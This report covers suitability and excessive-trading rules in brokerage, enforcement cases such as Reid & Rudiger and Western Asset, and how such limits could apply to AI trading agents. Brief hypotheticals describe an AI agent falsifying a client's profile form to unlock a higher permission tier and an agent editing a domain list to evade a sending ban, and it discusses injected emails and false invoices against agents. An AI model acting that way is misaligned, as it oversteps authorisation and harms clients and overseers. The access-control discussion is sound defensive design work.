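Each new fund might have matched its buyer's profile. The problem was the cost of switching, which a test of the purchase alone would miss. Software could have caught these trades by flagging any purchase of Class A shares made around the same time as a sale of other Class A shares that the client had held for under a year. A person could then have asked the broker why the client needed to change fund companies.

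FINRA also enforces Reg BI. It brought 21 formal actions in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 44 in 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor's report from FINRA's annual conference. In one of them, brokers had advised more than 400 customers to open accounts that charged a fee for financial planning they already received through other accounts. Their firm had given them no guidance on evaluating such recommendations. The firm repaid nearly $600,000 and paid a $100,000 fine.

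### Options tiers and false profiles

A firm can also use the profile to decide which kinds of trade a client may make at all. Options are the main example. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a certain date. The buyer can lose only what she paid for the option, but the seller can lose far more. Suppose the retired client sells a call option for $200 on 100 shares at $50 each, and doesn't own the shares. If the price rises to $120, she must buy them for $12,000 and sell them for $5,000, which leaves her $6,800 worse off, and her loss grows if the price rises further.

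Brokers therefore commonly grant options permissions in tiers. The lowest tier might let a client sell calls only on shares she already owns. Successively higher tiers let her buy options, combine several in one trade, and sell options without owning the shares. The client fills in a form about her finances, experience and objectives, and the firm uses it to assign her a tier. The trading system then only has to check whether her tier allows the type of order she places.

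This is much faster than judging every order, and it also works in self-directed accounts, which Reg BI does not cover. But every later check depends on the original decision, so if the form is wrong, a system that works as designed will still enforce the wrong permissions for years.

Robinhood made this mistake on a large scale. From December 2017, it let algorithms, known as "option account approval bots", decide who could trade options, with little oversight from managers. The bots often approved people whose information was inconsistent or illogical. Thousands of customers got access although they did not meet Robinhood's own criteria or their accounts contained red flags. In 2021, FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution, the largest financial penalty FINRA had imposed at the time. The penalty also covered misleading information and system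 outages. Robinhood neither admitted nor denied the charges.

Automation was only part of the problem. Software is good at spotting contradictions, such as a 19-year-old who claims ten years of trading experience, and can send them to a person, but the bots approved applications with contradictions like this. Clients who want to trade options also have a reason to exaggerate, and those who can reapply immediately after a refusal can work out which answers succeed.

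Firms can also introduce errors into profiles, as J.P. Morgan Securities did when it changed clients' recorded risk tolerances without checking with them. If an AI agent needs a higher permission tier for its task and can access the application form, it might fill in whatever answers unlock that tier. The client should have to confirm any change to the profile through a channel that the agent cannot use.

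### How far profiles shape human advice

Suitability rules rely on advisers to use the client profiles they collect. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) tested whether they do, using records from Canadian mutual fund dealers. The main sample covered 5,920 advisers and 581,044 clients between January 1999 and June 2012. Advisers had recorded each client's risk tolerance, time horizon, financial knowledge, income and net worth on a "Know Your Client" form at the start of the relationship.

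Foerster and colleagues used a regression to see how well clients' traits predicted the share of their portfolios held in equities each year. Risk tolerance clearly mattered, as the least tolerant clients held about 40 per cent in equities on average and the most tolerant about 80 per cent. But all the traits together explained only 13.1 per cent of the variation between clients. Adding a separate term for each adviser, which captures whatever that adviser's clients have in common, raised the figure to 31.6 per cent. For clients with the same recorded traits, the equity share differed by 20 percentage points between an adviser at the 25th percentile and one at the 75th.

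Foerster and colleagues tested whether clients simply choose advisers who think as they do by looking at clients who had changed advisers. Their model included a separate term for each client to account for lasting traits not captured by the form. Adding the adviser terms still raised the explained variation from 30 to 45 per cent. More than half of the advisers kept their own investments at their firms, and the risk in an adviser's portfolio was the strongest predictor of the risk in the clients' portfolios.

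The study probably shows that suitability rules allow a wide range of advice, and that advisers' own tastes strongly influence what they recommend within that range. It does not show that these advisers broke any rule, because two quite different portfolios can both suit the same person. The data also come from one country, one type of dealer and a period that ended in 2012. Clients paid nearly 2.7 per cent of their assets a year in fees, which is a lot for a portfolio that mostly resembles the adviser's own.

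### What AI models do with a profile

AI models have default leanings on risk too. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that each model it tested had its own default risk profile. Gemini's was moderately risky and very consistent, Llama's was more cautious, and GPT's was moderately aggressive and varied the most. All of the models adjusted their profiles when told about a client's age, wealth or experience, but by different amounts.

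When given a client's full profile, models seem to have nearly the opposite fault from the Canadian advisers. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other traits varied almost independently. They asked four OpenAI models, GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4, to build each client a portfolio from the same 20 products. They trained simpler statistical models to predict the allocations from the clients' traits, which showed how much weight each trait carried.

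The simple model explained 88 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's allocation to equities. Ross and Lo measured how far the advice depended on a few traits by squaring each trait's share of the total weight and adding up the squares. The result is 1 if a single trait determines everything and close to 0 if many traits count equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 for equities, about what it would score if one trait had 88 per cent of the weight. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried 57 to 88 per cent of the weight, and income barely counted. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly. Requiring the models to search the web made their portfolios more diversified, but three of the four then gave different clients more similar portfolios.

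Ross and Lo regard this pattern as inconsistent with suitability, which requires an adviser to consider the client's full circumstances. That may be too strong for any one recommendation, because Rule 2111 allows the importance of each factor to vary with the facts. But the pattern is still a serious weakness in a system that advises many people. A 30-year-old and an 80-year-old who tick the same box should usually get noticeably different portfolios.

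The box is also unreliable. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used an American survey that had asked the same people about their willingness to take risks in 2007 and again in 2009. On a four-level scale, 41 per cent of them gave a different answer the second time. The researchers took 800 of these households and asked seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, how much of each household's money should be in stocks. They asked once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping every other fact the same.

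Where the answer changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by at most 4.2 points. For the retired client, a 25-point swing from ticking a different box would mean putting $100,000 more or less into stocks.

Some movement is right, since people do change their minds, and the two surveys fell on either side of the 2008 financial crisis. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used a standard formula for noisy measurements. Clients' answers in the two years had a correlation of 0.47, and facts such as age and income predicted 21 per cent of the variation in answers. An adviser should therefore give an unexpected answer a weight of (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21), or about 0.33. If a client's circumstances suggest she is at level 2 and she answers 3, the best estimate of her real attitude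 is about 2.33. Discounting answers in this way would have made the models' swings 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller. This estimate assumes that a model told that an answer is very reliable responds as it would to the client's true attitude.

Telling the models that the answer was unreliable worked less well. It reduced the swings in some models' advice, but the models now advised clients who had refused to take any risk to hold 22 per cent in stocks instead of 4 per cent. An adviser who did that to the retired client would be overriding her. A single clarifying question worked much better, cutting the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 in a scripted test where the client corrected a mistaken answer. When the client instead confirmed that her view had changed, the models still adjusted their advice. FINRA similarly expects firms to clarify what clients mean when their objectives conflict, though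 it generally lets brokers rely on an answer that raises no red flags.

These experiments measured recommendations, not losses, so they can't show how many people such advice would harm. Human advisers also overreact to noisy answers if they follow a questionnaire closely. But Bakshi and colleagues cite research in which a model's advice responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as human advisers' did.

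### Permissions derived from the user and the task

Outside finance, researchers have tried to work out an agent's permissions from the user's request, since no developer can list the permissions for each new task. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest "policy assistants", AI models that would ask the user about gaps in her instructions before setting the agent's limits.

Most existing methods infer the limits without such a conversation. *DRIFT* (2025) prompts a model to break the user's task into steps, list the shortest sequence of tool calls that would complete it, and write down the parameters and conditions for each call. If the retired client asked an agent to put $40,000 into a named bond fund, the list might contain one call each to check her cash, get the price and place the order, with the fund and the amount fixed. It would not include a call to sell her other holdings.

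*ActGov* (2026) also matches the user's original request to the minimum set of tools and resources needed for it. A model drafts the general policies from tool descriptions, records of harmless tasks and examples of successful attacks. An automated checker then looks for gaps and contradictions in the draft. The model can only propose rules at this stage.

An agent often learns what it needs to do only after it has started. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay someone whose name is in an email. If the agent could pay anyone the email named, an attacker could get paid by sending a false invoice. Under *Trident*, a fixed policy sets the outer limit, for instance one payment to a vendor already on file. A model chooses from a library of rule templates that stay within that limit. It may narrow a template, for example by lowering the cap to $2,500 at the user's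 request, but it cannot widen one or write its own. The email can then supply only the payee's name. Any permission beyond those already authorised needs the user's confirmation and must still fall within the outer limit.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of this research, points out that information can help an agent decide without giving it authority. Because a task description may leave out the user's preferences, the survey also describes methods that ask her for them or predict her choices from context. One system, Janus, first applies the user's standing rules and passes anything the rules don't approve to a permission assistant, which can consult her.

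These methods mostly check whether the task requires an action, not whether the action suits the client. Suppose the retired client tells her agent to buy the speculative bond. A policy derived from her request would allow only that purchase, so it would satisfy least privilege and still let her put $40,000 into something she may not be able to afford. If she asks only for "steady income at moderate risk", the model that writes the policy has to decide which investments qualify, so it makes the suitability judgement itself, possibly without seeing her profile.

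Options tiers suggest a way to combine the client's profile with her request. The profile could set the outer limit, as the fixed policy does in *Trident*, and the request could narrow it. For the retired client, the outer limit might exclude options, borrowing and unrated bonds. Her request would then narrow it to purchases of up to $40,000 in bond funds. A misleading web page could not widen either limit, and a model would only have to judge which of the remaining funds fits her best.

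The outer limit would still depend on how well the profile describes the client. It would also sometimes block a reasonable choice, such as the $4,000 holding in the speculative bond, so she would need a way to change the limit. Before setting the limits, the software could ask her whether "moderate risk" includes an investment she can't sell for five years, and record her answer in the profile.

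## Limits on a series of actions

An agent restricted to bond funds that suit the retired client could still seriously harm her by switching between them too often. Suppose her broker charges 2 per cent on every purchase and every sale. Moving her $40,000 from one suitable bond fund to another then costs about $1,600, a year's income from a fund that yields 4 per cent. If the agent switches every month, the charges take more than a third of her money within a year, while her investments stay much the same. A reviewer who looks only at the latest purchase would miss this harm, because that purchase is just a moderate-risk fund with a 2 per cent charge.

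A series of trades can be unsuitable even if every trade in it passes the suitability test, because costs add up across trades and each test covers only one trade.

### The duty and the old requirement of control

The third duty in Rule 2111, *quantitative suitability*, applies to a series of recommendations. A broker must have a reasonable basis for believing that the transactions he recommends are not excessive taken together, given the client's profile, even if each is suitable by itself. Reg BI has a nearly identical clause for retail clients, with "best interest" in place of "suitable".

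Until 30 June 2020, FINRA's version bound only a broker who had "actual or de facto control" of the account. A broker has actual control if he has formal discretion, and de facto control if the client routinely does what he recommends. According to *FINRA Proposes to Remove "Control" as Quantitative Suitability Requirement*, a note by the law firm Burr & Forman, the control requirement came from decades of court cases on *churning*, which is excessive trading with intent to defraud the client or with reckless disregard for her interests. FINRA carried the requirement into the suitability rule in 2010. The requirement had some logic, since a client who weighs each recommendation and turns many down is herself deciding how much to trade.

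The control requirement also gave brokers a defence that had little to do with the harm. FINRA's *Quantitative Suitability* (2018), a request for comment, proposed dropping it while still requiring proof that the broker had recommended the trades. Reg BI then left control out as well. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) reports FINRA's reasoning that customers would benefit if it no longer had to prove control, and that firms would face little extra work because they generally reviewed accounts for excessive trading whoever controlled them. FINRA (2020) removed the requirement from the day Reg BI came into force. Churning still requires proof of control because it is a form of fraud.

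The change matters for AI agents that ask before each trade. A client who approves orders one at a time may never see their total cost, so her approvals are weak evidence that she wanted that much trading. But both duties still depend on a recommendation, so neither limits how often an outside agent trades if the broker has recommended nothing.

### Turnover and the break-even return

Regulators use two ratios to judge whether trading is excessive. *Annualised turnover* is a year's purchases divided by the account's average equity, which is the account's value minus anything the client has borrowed. *Annualised cost-to-equity* is a year's trading costs, including interest on borrowed money, divided by average equity. This ratio is the return the account must earn before costs for the client to break even.

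Take an account with average equity of $100,000. In one year the broker buys $900,000 of shares for it, and the trading costs $24,000:

Turnover = 900,000 / 100,000 = 9

Cost-to-equity = 24,000 / 100,000 = 24 per cent

If the shares return 8 per cent before costs, a good year by most standards, the client still loses about $16,000.

The cost-to-equity ratio equals turnover multiplied by the cost of each dollar of purchases, here 2.67 cents. Turnover measures how heavily the broker trades the account, and cost-to-equity measures what that trading costs the client relative to the account's equity. At a broker with very low charges, an account could have a turnover of 9 and a break-even return of less than 1 per cent.

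In enforcement cases, FINRA treats a turnover of 6 or a cost-to-equity ratio of 20 per cent as generally indicating that excessive trading has occurred. Neither number is in Rule 2111, where FINRA states that "no single test defines excessive activity" and lists the two ratios and in-and-out trading as factors that may support a finding. A cost-to-equity ratio of 19 per cent is therefore not a safe harbour, and a broker can still try to justify a turnover of 7 in a client's account.

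Both ratios are unreliable over short periods. If the retired client opens an account and invests all of it in the first month, her turnover for that month is 1, which annualises to 12 even though she has only bought her initial portfolio.

### Reid & Rudiger

In June 2026 FINRA expelled Reid & Rudiger, a small brokerage, and barred its two cofounders, Clifford Reid and Edward Rudiger, who settled without admitting or denying the findings. According to FINRA's *Order Accepting Offer of Settlement* (2026), they churned or excessively traded 20 accounts between February 2018 and October 2023. The accounts paid nearly $2.2 million in costs and lost more than $2.7 million.

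Marc Harrison, the majority owner, picked shares in large companies such as Twitter and Under Armour. Reid and Rudiger phoned customers to recommend them, then phoned again, usually one to three months later, to recommend selling those shares and buying others. They generally charged between 2 and 4 per cent on the purchase and again on the sale. Nearly every trade also carried a $99 fee. The SEC had told the firm in 2015 that much of this fee was really commission, and the firm renamed it a "service charge" in response.

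Most of the trades would probably have passed an individual check against the client's profile. The firm's records listed "speculation" as the objective for 18 of the 20 accounts, and shares in a well-known company are unlikely to be too risky for a speculator. FINRA answered that these customers had agreed to take risks, but not to follow a strategy whose costs made a profit virtually impossible.

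This is clearest in the smaller accounts. Over 14 calendar months, Customer A, who was in their seventies, paid $18,523 in costs on an average balance of $14,228. That is 130 per cent of the average balance, or 111.59 per cent a year. The shares Rudiger chose for this account rose in value overall, but the customer still lost $16,350.

| Account | Trades | Average value | Total costs | Annualised turnover | Annualised cost-to-equity | Months for costs to reach 20 per cent of equity |
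|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | $14,228 | $18,523 | 17.09 | 111.59% | 2.2 |
| E | 15 | $16,258 | $11,034 | 17.33 | 58.18% | 4.1 |
| L | 35 | $436,848 | $502,004 | 10.46 | 62.68% | 3.8 |
| O | 84 | $137,808 | $292,296 | 6.92 | 43.14% | 5.6 |
| G | 41 | $135,495 | $204,619 | 7.01 | 34.85% | 6.9 |

The last column assumes that costs built up evenly at the annualised rate. On that assumption, all 20 accounts, even Account G with the lowest cost ratio, would have used up a whole year's 20 per cent within seven months of active trading. Few of them traded often. Customer E's turnover of 17.33, the highest, came from only 15 trades in 13 months, so a limit on the number of orders would have missed it.

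The case also shows the effect of the control requirement. For the period before Reg BI, FINRA charged Rudiger with quantitatively excessive trading in eight accounts, where it found that he had de facto control and had solicited 98 per cent of the trades. Account L was not among them, although it had higher costs than any other account. FINRA gave no reason, but control may have been harder to show there. It used a different charge for account L, that nobody could reasonably think the strategy suited any customer. For trading after June 2020, when it no longer had to show control, FINRA could add two accounts outside the original eight.

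### What the supervisors could have seen

From March 2018, Reid & Rudiger's procedures required Kelli Mezzatesta, the chief compliance officer, or a designated supervisor to review every order ticket before the order was placed. Harrison did about half of these reviews for the two brokers. Under the procedures, the reviewer also received the account's value and a workbook listing every transaction and cost for up to two years. This was nearly all the information needed to calculate both ratios, but neither supervisor calculated them.

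Harrison checked commissions only to make sure that a sale and the purchase it paid for cost no more than 5 per cent combined. Switching an entire account for 4.9 per cent would pass that test, as would each of twelve such switches in a year, though together they would cost about 59 per cent of the account's average value. Mezzatesta reviewed the trades every day and every month, but these reviews largely repeated the first review. In nearly six years she never identified an account for further investigation.

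The firm could also have obtained the ratios without calculating them. Its clearing firm, which held the accounts and settled the trades, offered *exception reports* listing accounts whose turnover, cost-to-equity or other figures fell outside set levels. Mezzatesta knew about these reports but never ordered them.

FINRA's examiners had already alerted the firm on 2 March 2018, when they gave it a list of 15 accounts that had exceeded both warning levels in the year to March 2017. They also warned that its daily reviews would not reveal patterns over time. Rudiger went on trading excessively in seven of the listed accounts. Those seven paid about $905,000 in costs from late February 2018 onwards, roughly two-fifths of the total for all 20 accounts. He was still trading one listed account, Account O, in October 2023.

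FINRA did not file its complaint until March 2026, eight years after the examination. The ratios had identified the right accounts early, but no order depended on them. FINRA suspended Harrison and Mezzatesta from supervisory roles for three months and fined them $5,000 each.

### The Sutter complaint

InvestmentNews' *FINRA complaint slams California firm for 'ruinous' trading in senior client's account* (2026) describes a complaint that FINRA filed on 20 January against Sutter Securities, a San Francisco brokerage. A Sutter broker allegedly made 2,217 trades in 17 months, from March 2020 to July 2021, in two trust accounts belonging to an 89-year-old retired semiconductor executive. The client wanted long-term growth at moderate risk. He allegedly paid more than $2.9 million in costs and lost about $1.2 million on the trades.

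That works out at about six trades per trading day, costing an average of roughly $1,300 each. A charge of that size might not stand out on one ticket for a client with millions invested, but the totals would. Turnover reached 16, and the average holding lasted 17.3 days. More than 90 per cent of the trading allegedly used borrowed money, and by November 2020 the client owed $7.66 million. InvestmentNews gives a cost-to-equity ratio of up to 52 per cent for the months after Reg BI took effect. Lofchie, in *FINRA Charges Firm and CEO for Facilitating Excessive Trading*, gives 46 per cent, apparently for the whole 17 months.

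Keith Moore, then Sutter's chief executive, supervised the broker directly and reviewed the firm's retail trading and commissions. According to the complaint, he accepted the broker's explanation that he was copying the trades of an outside asset manager who traded little. A turnover report would have contradicted this within a few months. A breakdown of revenue by client might have done so too, since Lofchie notes that this one client's costs equalled nearly 35 per cent of the firm's commission revenue. The complaint alleges that Sutter's procedures required no review of either ratio.

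These are still only allegations. As of 12 February, Sutter and Moore had not answered the complaint and the case had no hearing date (FINRA, 2026). On 25 February, the chief hearing officer halted the case over a dispute about whether the defence lawyers, who used to work for FINRA, could take part. The case will stay on hold until she lifts the halt (FINRA, *Order Staying Proceeding and Appointing Deputy Chief Hearing Officer to Resolve Issue*, 2026). A separate FINRA case against Sutter, Moore and the firm Boustead Securities is going ahead, with a hearing set for February 2027 (FINRA, *Order Denying Respondent's Motion to Stay*, 2026).

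### Budgets and rate limits for AI agents

Six trades a day is slow for software. An automation that runs once a minute, which Robinhood's test agent allowed, could trade 390 times in a normal trading day. The user might have approved each trade if asked.

A *rate limit* caps the number of calls in a period. It is easy to enforce and stops a runaway loop, but it ignores the size of each call, so it would not have helped Customer E. A *spending budget* caps the total amount spent. The $40,000 that the retired client deposits for her agent limits only how much the agent can have invested at once, not how much it spends in total. The agent can sell everything and buy again, and twelve rounds of this produce $480,000 of purchases.

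A budget on total purchases would close that gap. Suppose the policy engine allows $80,000 of purchases in any 12 months, which is a turnover of 2 if the account stays near $40,000. Before each purchase, the engine adds the new amount to all purchases in the past year and any orders still waiting to execute, and refuses the order if the sum exceeds $80,000. If it didn't count waiting orders, the agent could send two orders at almost the same moment, and the engine could approve both even if together they exceeded the budget.

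The agent could then invest the $40,000 in January and switch funds once in February. If it tries to switch again in March and the engine checks only purchases, the engine will let it sell the old fund but not buy the new one, leaving her entirely in cash. Limits on a series of actions have to treat linked actions together, so the engine should check the planned purchase before it allows the sale. She must also be able to sell without buying anything, or the budget could keep her in a falling investment.

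### A rule that depends on earlier calls

Some rules depend on earlier actions but don't require a running total. *ActGov*, the system that matches permissions to the user's task, includes a record called "pending_obligation", which shows whether the user still has to give an approval that an earlier step made necessary.

Suppose the retired client's agent wants to move cash to an outside account whose number it found in an email. A rule requires her approval because the number came from an untrusted source. If the agent tries a different transfer before she has answered, a check based on this record would work as follows:

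1. The agent proposes the new transfer, and ActGov intercepts the call before it reaches the bank or broker.
2. ActGov converts the call and its context into a fixed set of records. Ordinary code fills in "pending_obligation" from the log of earlier steps. A model fills in only records that require reading, such as whether an account number came from an email.
3. A program compares the records with the policies. If one of them forbids transfers while an approval is outstanding, it refuses the call.
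4. ActGov adds the call and the refusal to the history, which the next check will use.
5. Once she approves, the record changes, and the agent can propose the transfer again. The call must still pass every other rule.

The same transfer can therefore fail at ten o'clock and pass at eleven. Because code reads the approval from the log, a persuasive email cannot make the transfer count as approved before she approves it. The policies stay fixed while the agent runs. This design could include a budget as another record that code computes, with the value "yes" if the next purchase would take the total over the limit.

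*ActGov* tests the whole system on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two benchmarks for agents that use tools, with several models and types of attack. The system consistently reduced the success rate of attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, and the agents could still do their tasks. It also significantly outperformed existing defences. These tests don't isolate the effect of the history rule, and they provide little evidence about overtrading, because they assume that the user's instruction is sound and that the danger comes from outside text. An agent can overtrade without receiving any malicious text, for example by switching funds every month because its user asked for the best available yield.

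### What a cumulative limit misses

A running total controls only the quantity it counts. One of Reid's clients, Customer Q, lost $394,707, of which trading charges made up $74,634, less than a fifth. A limit that halted trading early would have reduced the rest of the loss too, but only by accident. At a broker that charges no commission, cost-to-equity could stay near zero while an agent lost most of the account through bad choices. A turnover limit would catch frequent bad choices, but a single $40,000 purchase of the speculative bond adds only 1 to turnover, so the test of fit has to catch it.

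The total also has to cover all of the client's accounts. Sutter's client had two, and a separate limit on each would have allowed twice the trading. An AI agent might have access to the client's money through several brokers, none of which could see the total. The client could set one budget in the software around the agent, but if she added a second agent with its own budget, neither budget would cover the total.

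A fixed limit will also sometimes block sensible trades. If the retired client inherits $200,000 and wants to invest it, her purchases will jump for a good reason. FINRA's warning levels allow for this because they prompt someone to ask why an account is trading so much. A policy engine could similarly use two levels. At the lower level, it would refer the next order to the client and show her total costs so far. At the higher level, it would stop purchases until she changed the budget herself.

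## Written mandates and their translation into rules a machine can check

A limit of $80,000 on purchases in any 12 months, like the one for the retired client's agent, is a one-line mandate. Professional asset managers work under much longer ones. Someone has to translate these mandates into code before software can check orders against them, and several firms have made costly mistakes in doing so.

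### What a mandate contains

Suitability requires a fresh judgement on each recommendation, but under a mandate the client and the manager make most of that judgement before the first trade, by agreeing limits that are mostly numerical. The manager then has discretion within those limits. As with any fixed rule, a manager can comply with every limit and still invest badly.

A large client such as a pension scheme negotiates its limits and attaches them to the manager's contract, while a mutual fund publishes its limits. When the SEC (2011) charged two Schwab companies over a bond fund, it explained that American mutual funds must state certain investment policies in their public filings, including how far they may concentrate in a single industry. A fund can't depart from its concentration policy without its shareholders' approval.

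Suppose a small charity gives a manager $10 million to invest. Its mandate might contain these limits:

| Kind of limit | Example | What the software has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted instruments | Only listed shares, government bonds and corporate bonds | The type of each security |
| Exclusions | No companies involved in tobacco | Every line of business of each company |
| Concentration | No more than 5 per cent in any one issuer | Who issued each security, and the value of the whole portfolio |
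| Credit quality | No bonds rated below BBB−, the lowest "investment grade" | Current ratings, and which one to use when agencies disagree |
| Derivatives | Exposure of no more than 10 per cent, and only to reduce risk | The exposure that each contract creates, and the reason for it |

Derivatives are especially awkward because their cost is a poor guide to their risk. A futures contract on a share index might need a deposit of only $50,000 but gain or lose as much as shares worth $1 million would. The contract takes up 0.5 per cent of the charity's portfolio if measured by the deposit, but the full 10 per cent if measured by exposure. The words "only to reduce risk" are harder still to code, because an order has no field for the manager's purpose.

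### From contract text to a coded rule

A compliance officer has to interpret the rule "No more than 5 per cent of the portfolio in any one issuer" before a machine can check it. The officer needs to know whether a subsidiary counts as a separate issuer from its parent, whether the portfolio includes borrowed money, and whether the cap applies to the US government, whose bonds the charity might be willing to hold in large amounts. The two sides might agree to treat a parent and its subsidiaries as one issuer, leave out borrowed money and exempt Treasury securities.

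The firm then classifies every security it might buy, giving each one a type, an issuer, an industry and so on. It gets many of these facts from data vendors, along with prices and credit ratings. Only then can a programmer write the test. If the fund holds an amount *h* of an issuer's securities, the manager wants to buy *q* more with cash, and the fund is worth *V* in total, the order passes if

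(*h* + *q*) / *V* ≤ 0.05

The charity holds $450,000 of one company's securities, or 4.5 per cent of its $10 million portfolio, and the manager orders another $80,000. Paying from cash leaves the portfolio's total unchanged, so the holding would rise to 530,000 / 10,000,000 = 5.3 per cent, and the order fails because this exceeds the 5 per cent limit. The manager could buy at most $50,000.

A computer will do that division correctly every time, but its inputs are less reliable. If $100,000 of the existing holding is in bonds of a subsidiary that the vendor lists as a separate company, the software will count only $350,000, calculate 4.3 per cent and pass the order. If it counts a $1 million donation that the charity expects but has not yet paid in, it will calculate 4.8 per cent and also pass the order.

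Such tests date back to at least 1999, when *Automated compliance systems* (Ackerman, Mounts and Thomas) described checking trades against legal and client-imposed limits before execution as one of the main uses of technology in compliance.

### Limits at purchase and limits at all times

A portfolio can exceed a limit without anyone trading. If the company's securities rise by 15 per cent and nothing else changes, the charity's holding grows to $517,500 in a portfolio of $10,067,500, or 5.1 per cent. If the charity instead withdraws $1.5 million in cash, its $450,000 holding becomes 5.3 per cent of the remaining portfolio. These are *passive* breaches, which come from market movements or from money entering or leaving the fund. An *active* breach comes from a trade, and the $80,000 purchase would have caused one if it had not been stopped.

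Whether the manager has to respond depends on how the mandate words the limit. Under a *purchase test*, the cap applies only when he buys, so a portfolio that drifts over it is not in breach. He can keep the oversized holding but can't add to it. Under a *continuous test*, the cap applies every day. After the withdrawal he would have to sell $25,000 of the securities to get back to 5 per cent of $8.5 million, though a mandate may give him time to do so.

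Continuous tests can force clients to sell when prices are low. During the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies downgraded mortgage-backed securities held by clients of Western Asset Management, and some of those clients' guidelines no longer allowed them to keep the securities. According to the SEC (2014), the firm had to sell into a sharply declining market. It thought the prices were too low, so it arranged for dealers to buy the securities and immediately resell them to other Western Asset clients with more tolerance for risk. These trades avoided about $12.4 million in market costs, according to the law firm Goodwin in *SEC and DOL Reach $21 Million Settlement with Adviser* on JD Supra. Western Asset gave the whole saving to the buyers, but the SEC found that about half of it belonged to the sellers.

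A purchase test would have let those clients keep the securities, which might have recovered or lost far more. The better test depends on what worries the client. A pension scheme that could not survive large losses on risky bonds needs a limit on what it holds. If the scheme only worries that its manager likes risky bonds too much, a limit on what he buys may be enough.

Most checks on AI agents resemble purchase tests, because they run when the agent makes a tool call. But permissions can also change between calls. Zhou and Zhang describe a queued message whose sender has since lost approval to send it, and a stored copy of a document that remains after the agent loses access to the original. Both are close to passive breaches. A policy engine that checks only new calls would never check the stored copy, so keeping it within scope would take a separate, repeated check of what the agent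 holds.

### A redefined category: Schwab YieldPlus

Schwab marketed its YieldPlus bond fund as an alternative to cash with only slightly more risk than a money market fund. The fund's assets peaked at $13.5 billion in 2007. Its policy allowed no more than 25 per cent of its assets in any one industry, and originally counted non-agency mortgage-backed securities as an industry. These securities are claims on the payments from bundles of home loans, issued by private companies without the backing of a government agency.

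FINRA found that in late August 2006 the fund's board approved the manager's proposal to stop classing these securities as an industry. The 25 per cent limit remained but no longer applied to them. By February 2008 they made up about 40 per cent of the fund. The SEC put the share at about 50 per cent but gave no date.

The fund's share price fell by 9.3 per cent in the year to the end of February 2008, a serious loss for a fund sold as nearly cash. About 40 per cent of the sales Schwab had solicited since September 2006 were to people aged 65 or over. Withdrawals and falling prices cut the fund's assets to $1.8 billion within eight months. The SEC found that the fund had violated its policy because shareholders had never approved the change. Without admitting or denying the findings, the Schwab companies agreed to pay more than $118 million to settle the SEC's charges, which also covered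 misleading statements and the handling of inside information.

Before August 2006, a pre-trade check would have rejected an order that took these securities from 24 to 26 per cent of the fund. Afterwards, a check using the new definition would have passed the identical order with the same cap and arithmetic, and nobody would have needed to override a warning. An auditor who asked only whether anyone had raised the cap would have missed the change.

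A definition therefore needs as much protection as the number it goes with. This matters for AI agents because their rules tend to depend on lists and labels. Suppose a company forbids its agent to send files to anyone outside the firm, and the software uses a list of email domains to decide who is "outside". If the agent can edit that list, or an employee can do so without approval, they can get around the ban by changing the list.

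### A miscoded security: Western Asset

Western Asset's other failure began with one field in a database. In January 2007 the firm started buying privately placed securities called Glen Meadow Pass-Through Trust Certificates for its clients. The offering documents stated that pension plans covered by ERISA, the US law that protects workplace retirement plans, were ineligible to buy them.

The compliance system at first correctly listed the certificates as an asset-backed security, a type that it barred for ERISA clients. On 1 February, the day after a first purchase of $50 million, a compliance officer followed up on an exception report from the overnight check. As a result, the firm changed the security's type to "corporate debt", which matched how market data providers described it. The system automatically treated corporate debt as permissible for ERISA clients, so the change removed the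 ban. According to JD Supra, the staff who coded new securities relied on vendors such as Bloomberg and on the firm's own traders, and did not independently review offering documents.

The new label may well have been a reasonable description of the certificates, but the field that held it also determined who could own them. A person correcting the description therefore changed the permission without having to consider it. A separate eligibility field, which staff could fill in only from the offering documents, would have kept the ban in place. The firm could also have required a second person to approve any edit that made a security available to more clients.

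Western Asset bought about $90 million of the certificates for 99 ERISA accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. The error lasted 20 months, until a former client pointed it out in October 2008. By then the certificates had fallen sharply in value. The firm settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the findings and had to pay the clients more than $10 million.

Western Asset then made a second translation error while investigating the first. Its staff searched clients' guidelines for key words to find out whether any barred such securities. The SEC found that the searches missed relevant guidelines for two accounts of one client, and missed an unrelated breach for another. Keyword searches can miss a prohibition because clients can word the same one in many ways, including some that the searcher didn't think of.

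### Missing data: WisdomTree

WisdomTree, a New York asset manager, promised a stricter exclusion rule than its data allowed it to apply. From March 2020 it ran three small funds marketed as taking account of environmental and social factors. Their prospectuses said they excluded companies involved in fossil fuels or tobacco "regardless of revenue measures", so even a small sideline should have ruled a company out.

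According to the SEC's *In the Matter of WisdomTree Asset Management, Inc* (2024), the firm's main vendor offered five separate data sets on fossil fuels, and no vendor sold a single list under that name. WisdomTree bought the data sets on Arctic oil and gas exploration, thermal coal and oil sands, but not those on shale energy or on oil and gas. Shortly before the launch, it noticed that these data sets had missed some companies, and added a second vendor's list of energy-sector companies. That vendor classified companies by their main business, so a company that piped natural gas to homes counted as a utility and was not excluded.

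As a result, the funds held natural gas distributors, a steelmaker with a large stake in a company that had oil and gas reserves, and a railway that hauled coal, fracking sand and crude oil.

The software's handling of missing data made matters worse. When the main vendor had no research on a company's fossil fuel activities, WisdomTree did none of its own, and its model treated the company as eligible unless the second vendor's energy list flagged it. A rule that excluded unresearched companies would have followed the prospectus more closely. It would probably also have excluded many harmless companies until somebody researched them, work that the permissive default avoided.

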